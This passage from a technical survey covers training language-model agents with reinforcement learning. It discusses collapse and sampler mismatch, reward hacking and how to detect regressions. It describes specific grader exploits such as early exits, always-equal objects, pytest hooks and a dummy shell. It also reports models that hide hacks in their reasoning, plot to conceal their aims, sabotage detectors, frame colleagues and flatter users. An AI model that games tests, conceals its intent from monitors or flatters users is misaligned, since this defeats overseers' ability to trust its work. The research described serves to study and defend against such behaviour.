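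Clipping matters partly because trainers make several updates from each batch of attempts, so the later updates use text from an older version of the policy. Wang and colleagues increased the number of task groups per batch on ALFWorld from 8 to 16 to 32 while keeping the size of each update fixed, which meant more updates per batch. Success fell from 60.8% to 58.4% to 52.7%.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

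The data may not match the policy even before the first update. Training systems commonly use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients. Given the same weights and text, the two should assign every token the same probability, but they often differ slightly because they round numbers differently or add them in a different order. *T²PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) names low-precision text generation as one source of this mismatch.

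Write $\pi^{\text{gen}}$ for the probabilities in the generating program and $\pi^{\text{grad}}$ for those in the gradient program. The ratio that the update needs has two factors:

$$\frac{\pi^{\text{grad}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\text{gen}}_{\text{old}}}=\frac{\pi^{\text{grad}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\text{grad}}_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi^{\text{grad}}_{\text{old}}}{\pi^{\text{gen}}_{\text{old}}}$$

The first factor is the change in the policy since it generated the text, which clipping is meant to limit. The second is the mismatch between the programs. If a trainer recalculates the old probabilities with the gradient program, only the first factor appears in the update. The mismatch is still in the data, but it no longer affects clipping.

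To find the mismatch, a developer can calculate the second factor, $\rho$, for each token before any update, when it should always be 1. Averaging $\rho$ does not reveal a mismatch, because the average is 1 in expectation even when the programs disagree. Suppose the generating program gives two commands probabilities of 0.5 each, and the gradient program gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, which average to 1. The average of $-\log\rho$ is 0.02. This is the KL divergence between the two programs, which is zero only when they agree.

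Small differences compound over a long attempt. If each of 1,000 tokens is 0.1% less likely in the gradient program, the whole attempt is 63% less likely. An exact correction would need importance weights, which are as unstable here as they are for revisions written with a critique. A trainer can instead weight each token by its own capped ratio, or leave out tokens or attempts whose ratios are extreme. These corrections make the update steadier but add some bias.

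Other remedies try to remove the mismatch or make training less sensitive to it, and *RAGEN-2* cites two. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes a different 16-bit number format, and *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes a learning rate schedule.

Agents have another source of mismatch that better arithmetic can't fix. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RTPO* that an agent often works from a shortened or summarised history, while the trainer calculates probabilities from the full one. Suppose a coding agent opens a file for the second time because the first reading has dropped out of its history. The action had a probability of 0.6 given what the agent could see, but the trainer might give it 0.05 because reopening the file looks pointless given the full history. The ratio is then about 0.08, although the weights haven't changed. The hinted attempts in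 Hao and colleagues' study had the same problem.

Delay also affects long attempts. If a system updates the policy as soon as short attempts finish, the long ones are still running under older weights, so the data from the hardest tasks is the most outdated. RTPO stores the exact context the agent saw at each turn, restarts the task several times from that turn to compare different actions, and trains the last turn first. Li and colleagues report a 21.5% improvement over methods that assign credit to whole attempts and 10.8% over those that assign it by turn. RTPO changes the context, the credit and the age of the data together, so we can't tell from the overall gain which of them had caused the instability.

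### One cause or several

*T²PO* proposes another possible cause, hesitation. An agent may keep reasoning after its uncertainty has stopped changing, or repeat similar turns without making progress. The method ends the reasoning when uncertainty levels off and regenerates turns that resemble the previous one. This shortens attempts, which would also help if the cause were uneven credit, mismatched probabilities or delay. The method's success is therefore weak evidence that hesitation causes collapse, and most of the remedies above are similarly weak evidence for the theories behind them.

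Results on the KL penalty argue against a single cause.

| Study | Change to the KL penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *RAGEN-2* | Used to steady training | Mutual information stayed stable, with little gain in success |
| *Turn-PPO* | Removed | The crash still happened |
| *ARLArena* | Added to GRPO | ALFWorld success rose by 18.1 points |
| *ARLArena* | Strengthened | SAPO improved and CISPO got worse |

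The crash in *Turn-PPO* happened without a KL penalty, so a penalty can't have caused it. Template collapse may still depend on KL penalties in other runs, but *ARLArena* shows that they can also help a great deal.

The outputs differ too. *RAGEN-2* found runs with nearly perfect formatting and low mutual information, while Hao and colleagues found ruined formatting in a model that could still choose tools. These may be separate failures or successive stages of one failure. The two studies tracked different things, so their results don't show which is true. Measuring mutual information and stray control tokens in the same runs would show whether one regularly comes before the other.

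The failures probably all become permanent in the same way. An agent produces its own training data, so any fault that lowers its success also leaves fewer successful attempts to learn from in the next batch. Once every attempt fails in the same way, the reward provides no signal for recovery. This would explain why different faults can all reduce success to near zero, and why measures that slow changes to the policy help against several of them.

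All of this evidence comes from simulated tasks and fairly small models, mostly with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. *T²PO* also plots the same methods under several random seeds, and some of those runs collapse, which is a reason for caution about studies with only one run per method. A developer whose run collapses can learn more by returning to the last healthy checkpoint than by starting again. The first step there should be to compare the two programs' probabilities, because a mismatch would distort every later test and the comparison takes only a single pass over existing text. If the programs agree, the developer can restart from that checkpoint several times, changing only the clipping, the filter or the KL penalty each time, to see which change prevents the collapse.

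## Reward hacking by agents

Unlike most collapses, reward hacking keeps the reward high.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It applies to a pair of reward functions and a set of policies, and does not mention what the agent wants or understands. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of policy $\pi$, and $\tilde J(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

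$$\tilde J(\pi')>\tilde J(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi')<J(\pi)$$

A change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

Suppose the coding agent can fix a bug fully, fix half of it or do nothing, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The proxy gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so its rewards for these actions are 1, 0 and 0. If the agent must always take the same action, the pair is unhackable, because no switch that raises the proxy reward lowers the true one. But a language model assigns a probability to each action. An agent that always fixes half the bug has a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0. An agent that fixes the bug fully 25% of the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.25 on both. Moving from the first agent to the second raises the proxy reward and halves the true reward.

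Almost any imperfect proxy allows the same construction. If a pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant, one policy must be best by both measures and another worst by both. Mixing these two policies gives every average reward in between. Any third policy therefore matches some mixture on true reward and some, possibly different, mixture on proxy reward. In the example, the half fix matches a 50% mixture on true reward and a 0% mixture on proxy reward. Whenever the two percentages differ, a mixture with a percentage between them scores higher than the third policy on one measure and lower on the other. The pair is therefore unhackable only if the percentages agree for every policy, so the proxy must rank all policies as the true reward does.

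This argument works only for policies that can pick a plan at the start and follow it throughout. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that depend only on the current state, for which simple mixing doesn't work.

Restricting the set of policies can help. For any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot whose policies each clean a fixed subset of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning two particular rooms is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only one room is hackable, because cleaning that room gives a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two, even though cleaning two rooms is more valuable.

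The result for all policies also holds under milder restrictions, such as allowing only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because small changes of probability in every direction are still possible. For the same reason, limiting KL divergence can't make a hackable proxy unhackable.

The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the loss in true reward is tiny and training is very unlikely to find the pair. The definition also doesn't require cheating, as the example of the agent that gambled on a full fix shows. A developer who learns that a proxy is hackable knows that it isn't guaranteed to be safe, but doesn't know whether an agent will hack it.

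### Three hard cases

Reward hacking in the everyday sense defeats the purpose of a task, so to identify it, people have to decide what the purpose was. Suppose a user tells the coding agent only to make the tests pass, and it writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. If the user wants working software, this is a hack, even though the agent followed the instruction exactly. If the user needs a placeholder so that colleagues can work on another part of the program, the same code is fine. In training, the developer almost always wants working code, and can detect this special-casing by running the code on new inputs.

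An agent may also decline to answer in order to avoid a penalty. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, the agent earns more on average by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. The developer should want this if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. But if the developer raises the penalty to 4, an agent with a 70% chance of being right gets 0 for abstaining and an average of −0.5 for answering, although answering would be worth an average of 0.4 to the user. The proxy is hackable, but the agent is responding sensibly to a penalty that is too large. Few people would call one such refusal a hack, though an agent that refused every difficult task would defeat its purpose. A smaller penalty is the remedy in both cases.

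The third case is a harmless verbal habit. Suppose a judge model gives slightly higher scores to summaries that begin with "Good news", and the agent starts every summary that way. The proxy reward rises while the true reward stays the same. This doesn't meet the formal definition, which requires the true reward to fall, and it doesn't defeat the purpose of the task. Some researchers use a broader definition. In the experiments with planted judge biases, a rising bonus counted as hacking even if quality stayed flat, and Wang and colleagues include habits of style in their survey of reward hacking. The habit is worth investigating under either definition because it points to a flaw in the judge. If longer openers scored higher still, the agent might pad its summaries until they wasted the reader's time.

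These verdicts don't depend on the agent's intent. Code that switches off the tests earns the reward whether the agent meant to cheat or copied a line it didn't understand, and either way the update makes that code more likely. Intent matters more for predicting what the agent will do next. An agent that was looking for a way around the grader may well look for another after the developer closes the first, while an agent that copied a line probably won't.

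### What agents can reach

A chat model can raise its score only through the text the evaluator reads. A coding agent can also edit files, including the tests, and the grader usually has to run the agent's code to check whether it works. Over many turns, the agent can try a hack, see what happens and adjust it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports what METR and Redwood Research found about the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents' most common stated reason for joining in was to learn how their test's scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

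Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied three hacks of a common kind of grader. The grader uses pytest, a standard Python testing tool, and loads files the agent wrote. They compared it with a stricter grader that runs the solution in a separate process and checks the returned values directly.

| Hack | How it passes the first grader | Why it fails the stricter one |
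|---|---|---|
| Early exit | Ends the test program with a success status before any failure is on record | The solution never returns an answer |
| Always-equal object | Returns an object that counts as equal to anything | The grader compares answers as text |
| Test hook | Adds a configuration file that makes pytest report failures as passes | The grader never loads the file |

Hu and colleagues count a submission as a confirmed hack if it contains one of these mechanisms, passes the first grader and fails the stricter one. They don't require evidence about intent. The mechanism alone isn't enough, because a correct solution may contain an exit command that never runs. Different verdicts from the two graders aren't enough either, because the stricter one may reject code for unrelated reasons.

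The criterion also misses some hacks. A program that stores the expected answers passes both graders because they use the same test inputs. Most of the two Qwen models' apparent successes under the stricter grader were programs of this kind.

Hu and colleagues trained four models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on hard programming-contest problems. One grader supplied the reward, and a stricter one was used only for auditing. All four models learned to hack, whether the system prompt described the hacks or the models had only read about them in documents earlier in training. Prompts that prohibited hacking delayed it and made it less common but didn't prevent it.

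The models' reasoning often hid the hack or presented it as legitimate, although nothing in the reward encouraged concealment. In the runs that relied on documents, a judge model compared the reasoning with each confirmed hack and found this in about 30% of cases for the Qwen models and nearly 100% for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have missed almost every hack by those last two models.

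Hacks can also spread to models that have had no such training. Hu and colleagues gave several models ten passing submissions from a trained Qwen agent, which favoured the test hook, as reference code for other tasks. Confirmed hacks made up 84.9% of the new submissions from Claude Opus 4.7, 76.5% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17.4% from Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% from GPT-5.5. When the references came from a Gemma agent that favoured the early exit, the share was no higher than 20% for any model. Hu and colleagues suggest that the test hook's configuration file looks like reusable test equipment, while a bare exit command looks out of place. Having an agent review the code reduced delivered hacks, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

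### A proposed common cause

Wang and colleagues' Proxy Compression Hypothesis is that all reward hacking, from verbal habits to altered tests, has one cause. Designers want an output to have many features, such as truthfulness, suitable tone and safety. An evaluator compresses these features into a score, so outputs of very different quality can receive the same score. For example, a valid proof and a convincing fake may both get full marks. Training then favours whichever is easier to produce. Repairing the evaluator may not end reward hacking, because the policy adapts to the repaired version.

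If "compression" covers every way in which a score can differ from the truth, the hypothesis can't be proved wrong, because every score leaves something out. Hu and colleagues' two graders run the same test inputs and return a single pass or fail, so they compress the results equally, yet one is open to three hacks that the other blocks. The hypothesis can still be defended under this broad definition, by counting as compression the information that the first grader loses earlier, when it lets the agent's files alter the test report.

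Researchers could test the hypothesis by measuring compression before training starts. They could collect pairs of outputs in which experts rank one above the other, then count how often the evaluator gives both the same score. If the hypothesis is right, evaluators with more of these ties should lead to more hacking, given the same policy and the same amount of training.

Wang and colleagues also expect hacking to get worse as models become more capable. The evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues' larger policy began to over-optimise at about the same KL divergence as their smaller one. But both policies could only write answers, and capability may matter more when an agent can tamper with its environment.

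### From hacking to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning tricks for passing tests can lead an agent to misbehave even where there are no tests to pass. They gave a pretrained model information about the same three hacks, either by training it further on synthetic documents or through the system prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, chosen because the model could hack them.

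As the model learned to hack, it began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the coding tasks. In 50% of its responses to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims. When asked to help build a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It also cooperated with malicious users. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad misbehaviour that results from narrow training.

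Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts improved the model's behaviour in chat, but the model still misbehaved in agent tasks. Three other measures worked: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in the system prompt during training that hacking is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

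The word "natural" in the paper's title is open to challenge. The model didn't have to discover the hacks, and the documents could have taught it both how to hack and to associate hacking with bad character. The tasks were selected for being hackable, so they don't show how often hacking would arise in a typical training run. The model, tasks and training methods are also private, so outsiders can't repeat the original experiment.

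Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used open models to rebuild an earlier experiment. Their work at the UK AI Security Institute covered two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models, with 7 to 120 billion weights. All four learned to hack when the system prompt described the hacks, even though it also told them to avoid those hacks. When information about the hacks came only from documents, only the Olmo models learned to hack.

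The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the worst of the document-only runs, Olmo 7B misbehaved in an average of 12.8% of trials across six tests. Most of this came from one test, in which a trading agent can frame a human colleague for breaking the rules. The model did so 65% of the time, but averaged only 2.4% on the other five. Olmo 7B wasn't clearly worse than a control model that had the same training without the opportunity to hack. Olmo 32B had lower rates, 5.7% and 6.3% in two runs, but its increase over the control was significant.

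Golechha and colleagues also found support for the objection to the documents. Two of the four models misbehaved more after reading them, before any reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic had seen no such increase.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest solutions would fail. Misbehaviour rose when the model began to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. The system prompt hinted at the hacks, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model discovers them on its own.

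Researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wide variety of hackable coding tasks without telling them about any hacks. Both models learned to hack often and also hacked some unfamiliar tasks, but their scores on Anthropic's six tests of wider misbehaviour stayed close to zero. The training tasks required many different hacks, so the models may have learned a collection of separate tricks. The choice of models may also have mattered, since GPT-OSS had shown little misbehaviour at the UK institute.

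Reward hacking learned in training doesn't always carry over to new situations. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned models on some exploits and tested them on others. The Qwen models hacked more on the new exploits only when asked to hack, while the GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that hacking learned from training examples grew under reinforcement learning and carried over to unfamiliar domains.

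The replications support the claim that learning to hack can make a model misbehave more widely, but not that it usually does. A plausible explanation is that models learn from pretraining to associate cheating with bad character, so training that rewards cheating also strengthens other bad traits. If so, the effect would depend on how strong this association is in a given model and on whether the prompt makes hacking look like cheating.

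### Changing the prompt or the environment

Inoculation prompting fits this explanation. In one prompt, Jose and Stastny tell the model, "Your only goal is to pass the tests", and add that reward hacking counts as aligned behaviour in this case. The resulting code is as useless as before, but the model no longer disobeys instructions by writing it. What the model learns from special-casing a test may therefore depend on whether doing so goes against its instructions.

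The replications differ on how well inoculation prompts work. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models given these prompts learned to hack but misbehaved about as little as models that never learned to hack. In the UK institute's experiment, a prompt that asked the model to hack led to the highest average misbehaviour. Golechha and colleagues agree that this result is weak evidence, because the rates were low and the margins of error were wide.

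An inoculation prompt works only if the developer controls the later training. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to teach a model the same message in advance, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model described hacking favourably, even when challenged. But once it had learned to hack, it misbehaved more than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined misbehaviour scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without the documents ($p=0.008$).

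The documents may have strengthened the link between hacking and misbehaviour that they were meant to break. Other documents, which linked hacking to a particular style of ethical reasoning, did change how the model reasoned after it learned to hack. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, but their results show that a model's stated opinion of hacking does not reliably predict how it will behave after further training. Ordinary tests may also miss misbehaviour, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misbehaviour that returns in particular contexts.

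Inoculation also doesn't stop the agent from hacking, so a developer who wants working code still has to close the loopholes, for example by running the agent's code in a separate process, keeping the tests and grader where the agent can't edit them, and using inputs it hasn't seen. When Jose and Stastny removed the loopholes from their tasks, training didn't increase misbehaviour. An agent with network access can reach much more than the grader. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and has its strongest models try to break out of the training system.

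Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects can teach models concealment. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which models trained against a monitor that read their reasoning kept hacking but hid their intentions. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines therefore recommend that automated graders not see the model's reasoning during training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

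Closing loopholes is slow because a capable agent may find one the developer hasn't thought of. In the experiment with Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, some tasks had tests that the agent could neither overwrite nor special-case, and the researchers expected getting past them to take real reasoning about each task. But GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reported success.

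## Detecting regressions

An agent that has learned to fake passing a test will keep passing it however bad its work becomes. To find out whether training has made the agent worse, a developer has to measure something that training couldn't have inflated.

A regression test for a trained agent compares it with a fixed earlier checkpoint, on tasks that neither version trained on, using a measure of success that was not part of the reward. The developer decides how large a drop will trigger an alarm before seeing any results. Skipping any of these steps can let regressions go undetected. If each checkpoint is compared only with the one before it, ten drops of half a point can each be too small to trigger the alarm but add up to five points. Scores on training tasks can hide a loss on new problems, as they did for SDPO in programming. A measure that shares the reward's flaws rises when the agent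 exploits them, and a developer who sets the threshold after seeing the results can choose one that the new version meets.

Regressions can also appear after release. *AgentAssay* (2026) opens with a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, because the provider has silently updated the underlying model. The paper counts a drop in quality as a regression only if it is statistically significant, so a developer who runs too few tasks can miss a real drop.

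### Comparing two checkpoints

Suppose the earlier checkpoint passes 310 of 500 held-out tasks (62%) and the later one passes 290 (58%). If the two results came from separate samples of tasks, the difference divided by its standard error would be

$$z=\frac{0.62-0.58}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.62\times0.38}{500}+\dfrac{0.58\times0.42}{500}}}=1.29$$

Two equally good versions would produce a drop at least this large about 10% of the time, so on its own the drop looks like weak evidence of a regression. Because both versions attempted the same tasks, their results can also be compared task by task.

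| | Later version passes | Later version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version passes | 280 | 30 |
| Earlier version fails | 10 | 180 |

The 460 tasks on which the versions agree give no reason to prefer either. If the versions were equally good, the other 40 tasks should split between losses and gains like coin tosses. With $b=30$ losses and $c=10$ gains,

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{20}{\sqrt{40}}=3.16$$

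The exact chance of 30 or more losses in 40 tosses is 0.11%. The drop is still four points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 6.5. The first calculation gave a weaker result because it was suited to two unrelated agents, which at these pass rates would disagree on about 240 tasks rather than 40.

This is McNemar's test, from 1947. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided version to check whether compressing a model has made it worse. On about 25,000 questions, one compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B scored 0.79 points below the original, and the test gave a p-value of 0.00002. A rule that ignores drops below two points would have missed this drop. Another compressed version changed almost as many results (8.7%, against 9.0% for the first) with no loss of accuracy, so the number of changed results is of little use without their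 direction. Rerunning the same model or moving it to different hardware also changed 1.3% to 2.8% of results, because of rounding.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest saving money by dropping questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran the model ten times, with some randomness, on a set of 12,032 questions and removed those it always passed or always failed. This almost halved the set while keeping 86% to 89% of the changes that compression caused. The method makes sense for compression, which disturbs a model only slightly. It is riskier after reinforcement learning, because the new checkpoint might lose a skill that the old one never failed at.

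### How much agents vary between runs

An agent's results vary much more from run to run than answers to single questions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each setting. Within each setting, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, which makes the model's choice of tokens least random.

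Small differences early in a run lead agents to act differently later. In two runs at temperature zero on a bug in the web framework Django, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. If the tasks vary independently, two runs of the same agent will differ on about 112 of the 500 tasks. The invented comparison above had only 40 differences, so it describes an unusually steady agent. With 112 differences, the same four-point drop gives $z=20/\sqrt{112}=1.89$, which is borderline evidence.

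Repeating the runs helps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ points at the 5% level, a developer needs about

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each version, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. With $\sigma=1.5$, this gives 3 runs for a four-point difference, 9 for two points and 36 for one. The last two figures match those of Bjarnason and colleagues. Many published improvements of two or three points rest on one run per task.

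More runs on these 500 tasks give a more precise estimate of how well the agent does on them, but estimating how well it does on other tasks requires more tasks. A pass rate can also stay level while the quality of the passing work falls, so *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) grades the agent's output on a continuous scale. It uses 52 runs of each pairing it tests, all on a single task, so its results are detailed for that task but don't cover others.

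### A hundred metrics

A developer who tracks 100 metrics and tests each at the 5% level should expect about five alarms even if nothing has changed. If the metrics are independent, the chance of no alarms is 0.6%.

The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of metrics, so each metric needs a p-value below 0.0005. The matched comparison above, at 0.0011, would no longer count. Tracking more metrics therefore makes a real regression harder to confirm. A developer can instead choose in advance a few metrics that can block a release, and treat alarms from the rest as tentative until they are retested on new tasks. If all five alarms were false, retesting them at the original level would have a 77% chance of clearing all five.

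Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine results from several benchmarks into one decision. The first pools all the gains and losses, which works best when the damage is widespread. The second takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a drop and compares it with simulations of the worst result chance alone would produce, which suits damage confined to one skill. The third combines the benchmarks' p-values and falls between the two. The method raises an alarm if any of the three gives a p-value below 0.05. This rule could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time, although Kübler and colleagues found the actual rate to be lower. Their headline claim, that the method detects drops as small as 0.3 points, rests on p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076, none of which would survive a correction for running three tests.

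### Signals in the training log

Held-out evaluations are too slow to run after every update, so developers also watch numbers that training produces along the way.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward against held-out score | Over-optimisation or reward hacking, if only the proxy rises | Flaws that both measures share |
| Reward variance within groups | Collapse, if all attempts at a task start to earn the same | Also falls when the agent masters its tasks, and noisy rewards keep it high |
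| Entropy | Collapse, through a steep fall or a spike | Can stay high while the agent ignores the task |
| Length | Padding, empty answers or a loss of checking | A hack can be as long as an honest solution |
| KL divergence | Drift from the starting model, including a sudden surge before collapse | Counts harmless and harmful changes alike |
| Input dependence, such as the mutual-information measure | Template collapse | An agent can repeat the details of a task and then ignore them |

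Only the held-out score can show a regression directly, and only in the skills it covers. A developer can use the other signals to decide when to run the slower tests.

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues point out that KL divergence combines every change in the policy into one number. Suppose training raises the share of replies that mention goblins from 0.1% to 1%. If we count only whether a reply mentions goblins, this adds 0.014 to the KL divergence. Suppose the agent also used to open its replies with "Sure" or "Certainly" equally often and now always writes "Certainly". This harmless change adds 0.69, about 50 times as much.

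The survey also warns that a signal, like a proxy reward, becomes less useful once training optimises against it, so at least one signal should stay out of the reward and the loss.

Developers can also test the evaluator. The survey describes a method that changes an answer's formatting, separately damages its meaning, and compares how much the score changes in each case. If the score responds mostly to formatting, a rising reward probably doesn't mean the answers are improving. A system that reads the outputs, such as RHDA in Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted biases, can also detect shortcuts that barely affect any of these curves.

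### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces a regression that did not show up in any of these curves. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

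The increase didn't seem alarming until the count rose again with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI broke the count down by the personality users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other responses. The model had instructions to use playful language with this personality, which explained some of the difference but not why the mentions were increasing from one model to the next.

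OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained a creature word with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. If creature words didn't affect the reward, this would happen in about half of them. The account doesn't give the number of datasets or how much higher the scores were, so outsiders can't judge how strong this evidence is.

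The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, yet the words also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred. It also found that developers had reused model outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, and that GPT-5.5's examples contained many goblins and gremlins. A model could therefore learn by imitation a habit that an earlier model had learned from a reward. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would have tested more directly whether that reward caused the increase, since some other reward might have favoured the same words.

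OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It used the words more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the words.

The company says that no evaluation score plunged and no training metric spiked. This would be expected, because the usual evaluations grade one answer at a time for qualities like correctness, and an answer can mention a goblin and still be correct. The reward didn't reveal the problem either, since it was rising for the outputs that caused it. The problem was how often the word "goblin" appeared across many answers, which nobody had thought to measure.

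An ordinary test set would also have been too small. If one reply in 10,000 mentioned goblins before the 175% rise, a tester would expect 0.05 mentions in 500 replies before the rise and 0.14 after. At the same rates, a million replies from each version would give about 100 and 275 mentions, so $z=175/\sqrt{375}=9.0$. That difference would still be significant after correcting for comparisons of 50,000 different words. Someone would still have to read the results, because users may be asking about different things. OpenAI's search found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the habit, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

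### The warning about GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had released a more serious regression even though some of its testers had noticed something wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

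OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had said more simply that the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

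The finished model passed its offline evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also did well in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about tone and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the good results against a vague warning, and it released the model.

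The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI says the measures in its A/B tests include side-by-side preferences, usage, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had trained the model to earn good thumbs ratings, so a good result partly showed that the training had worked as designed, and it couldn't show whether agreeable answers were good for the people who liked them.

When testers report that a model feels wrong, a developer can turn that vague warning into a test by collecting the conversations that bothered them, writing new ones of the same kind, and running both the new and previous versions of the model on them. To test for sycophancy, the user in these conversations could state a false belief or propose a reckless plan, and graders who don't know which version wrote each reply could record whether it contains an objection. This takes longer than overruling the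 testers, but much less time than rolling back a released model.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. But an evaluation written in response to one regression may not catch the next, which can involve a different behaviour, as the goblin regression later did.

### Spotting hacks by comparison

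Reward hacks leave more evidence than a change of tone does, but language models still miss many of them. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents TRACE, a set of 517 coding conversations. 249 contain no hacks, and the rest contain hacks from 54 categories, such as changing a test or extending a time limit instead of speeding up slow code. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the conversations, and three software engineers checked them.

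Models had to find the hacks in either a single conversation or a group of five or ten, which imitates GRPO's groups of attempts. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single conversations and 63% on groups. Comparing conversations can reveal that one agent did something the others had no need to do.

These percentages are easy to misread. The paper calls the measure a detection rate and at one point describes 63% as the share of hacks found, but it defines the measure as a macro F1 score. For hacks, F1 combines the share of alarms that are right, $P$, with the share of hacks caught, $C$:

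$$F_1=\frac{2PC}{P+C}$$

Macro F1 averages the F1 score for hacked conversations with the F1 score for honest ones. On TRACE's overall mix, a coin toss would score about 50%. A detector that never raised a false alarm would score 45% if it caught 12% of the hacks, and 63% if it caught 35%. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved somewhat like this on single conversations, raising no false alarms but catching very few hacks.

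Detectors also had more trouble when the problem lay in what an action meant. They could usually name the type of hack when an agent had tampered with tests, but mostly failed when it had misused a tool or exploited leaked information. Some accepted a hack because the user in the conversation had accepted it, which is the same mistake as trusting the thumbs-up ratings.

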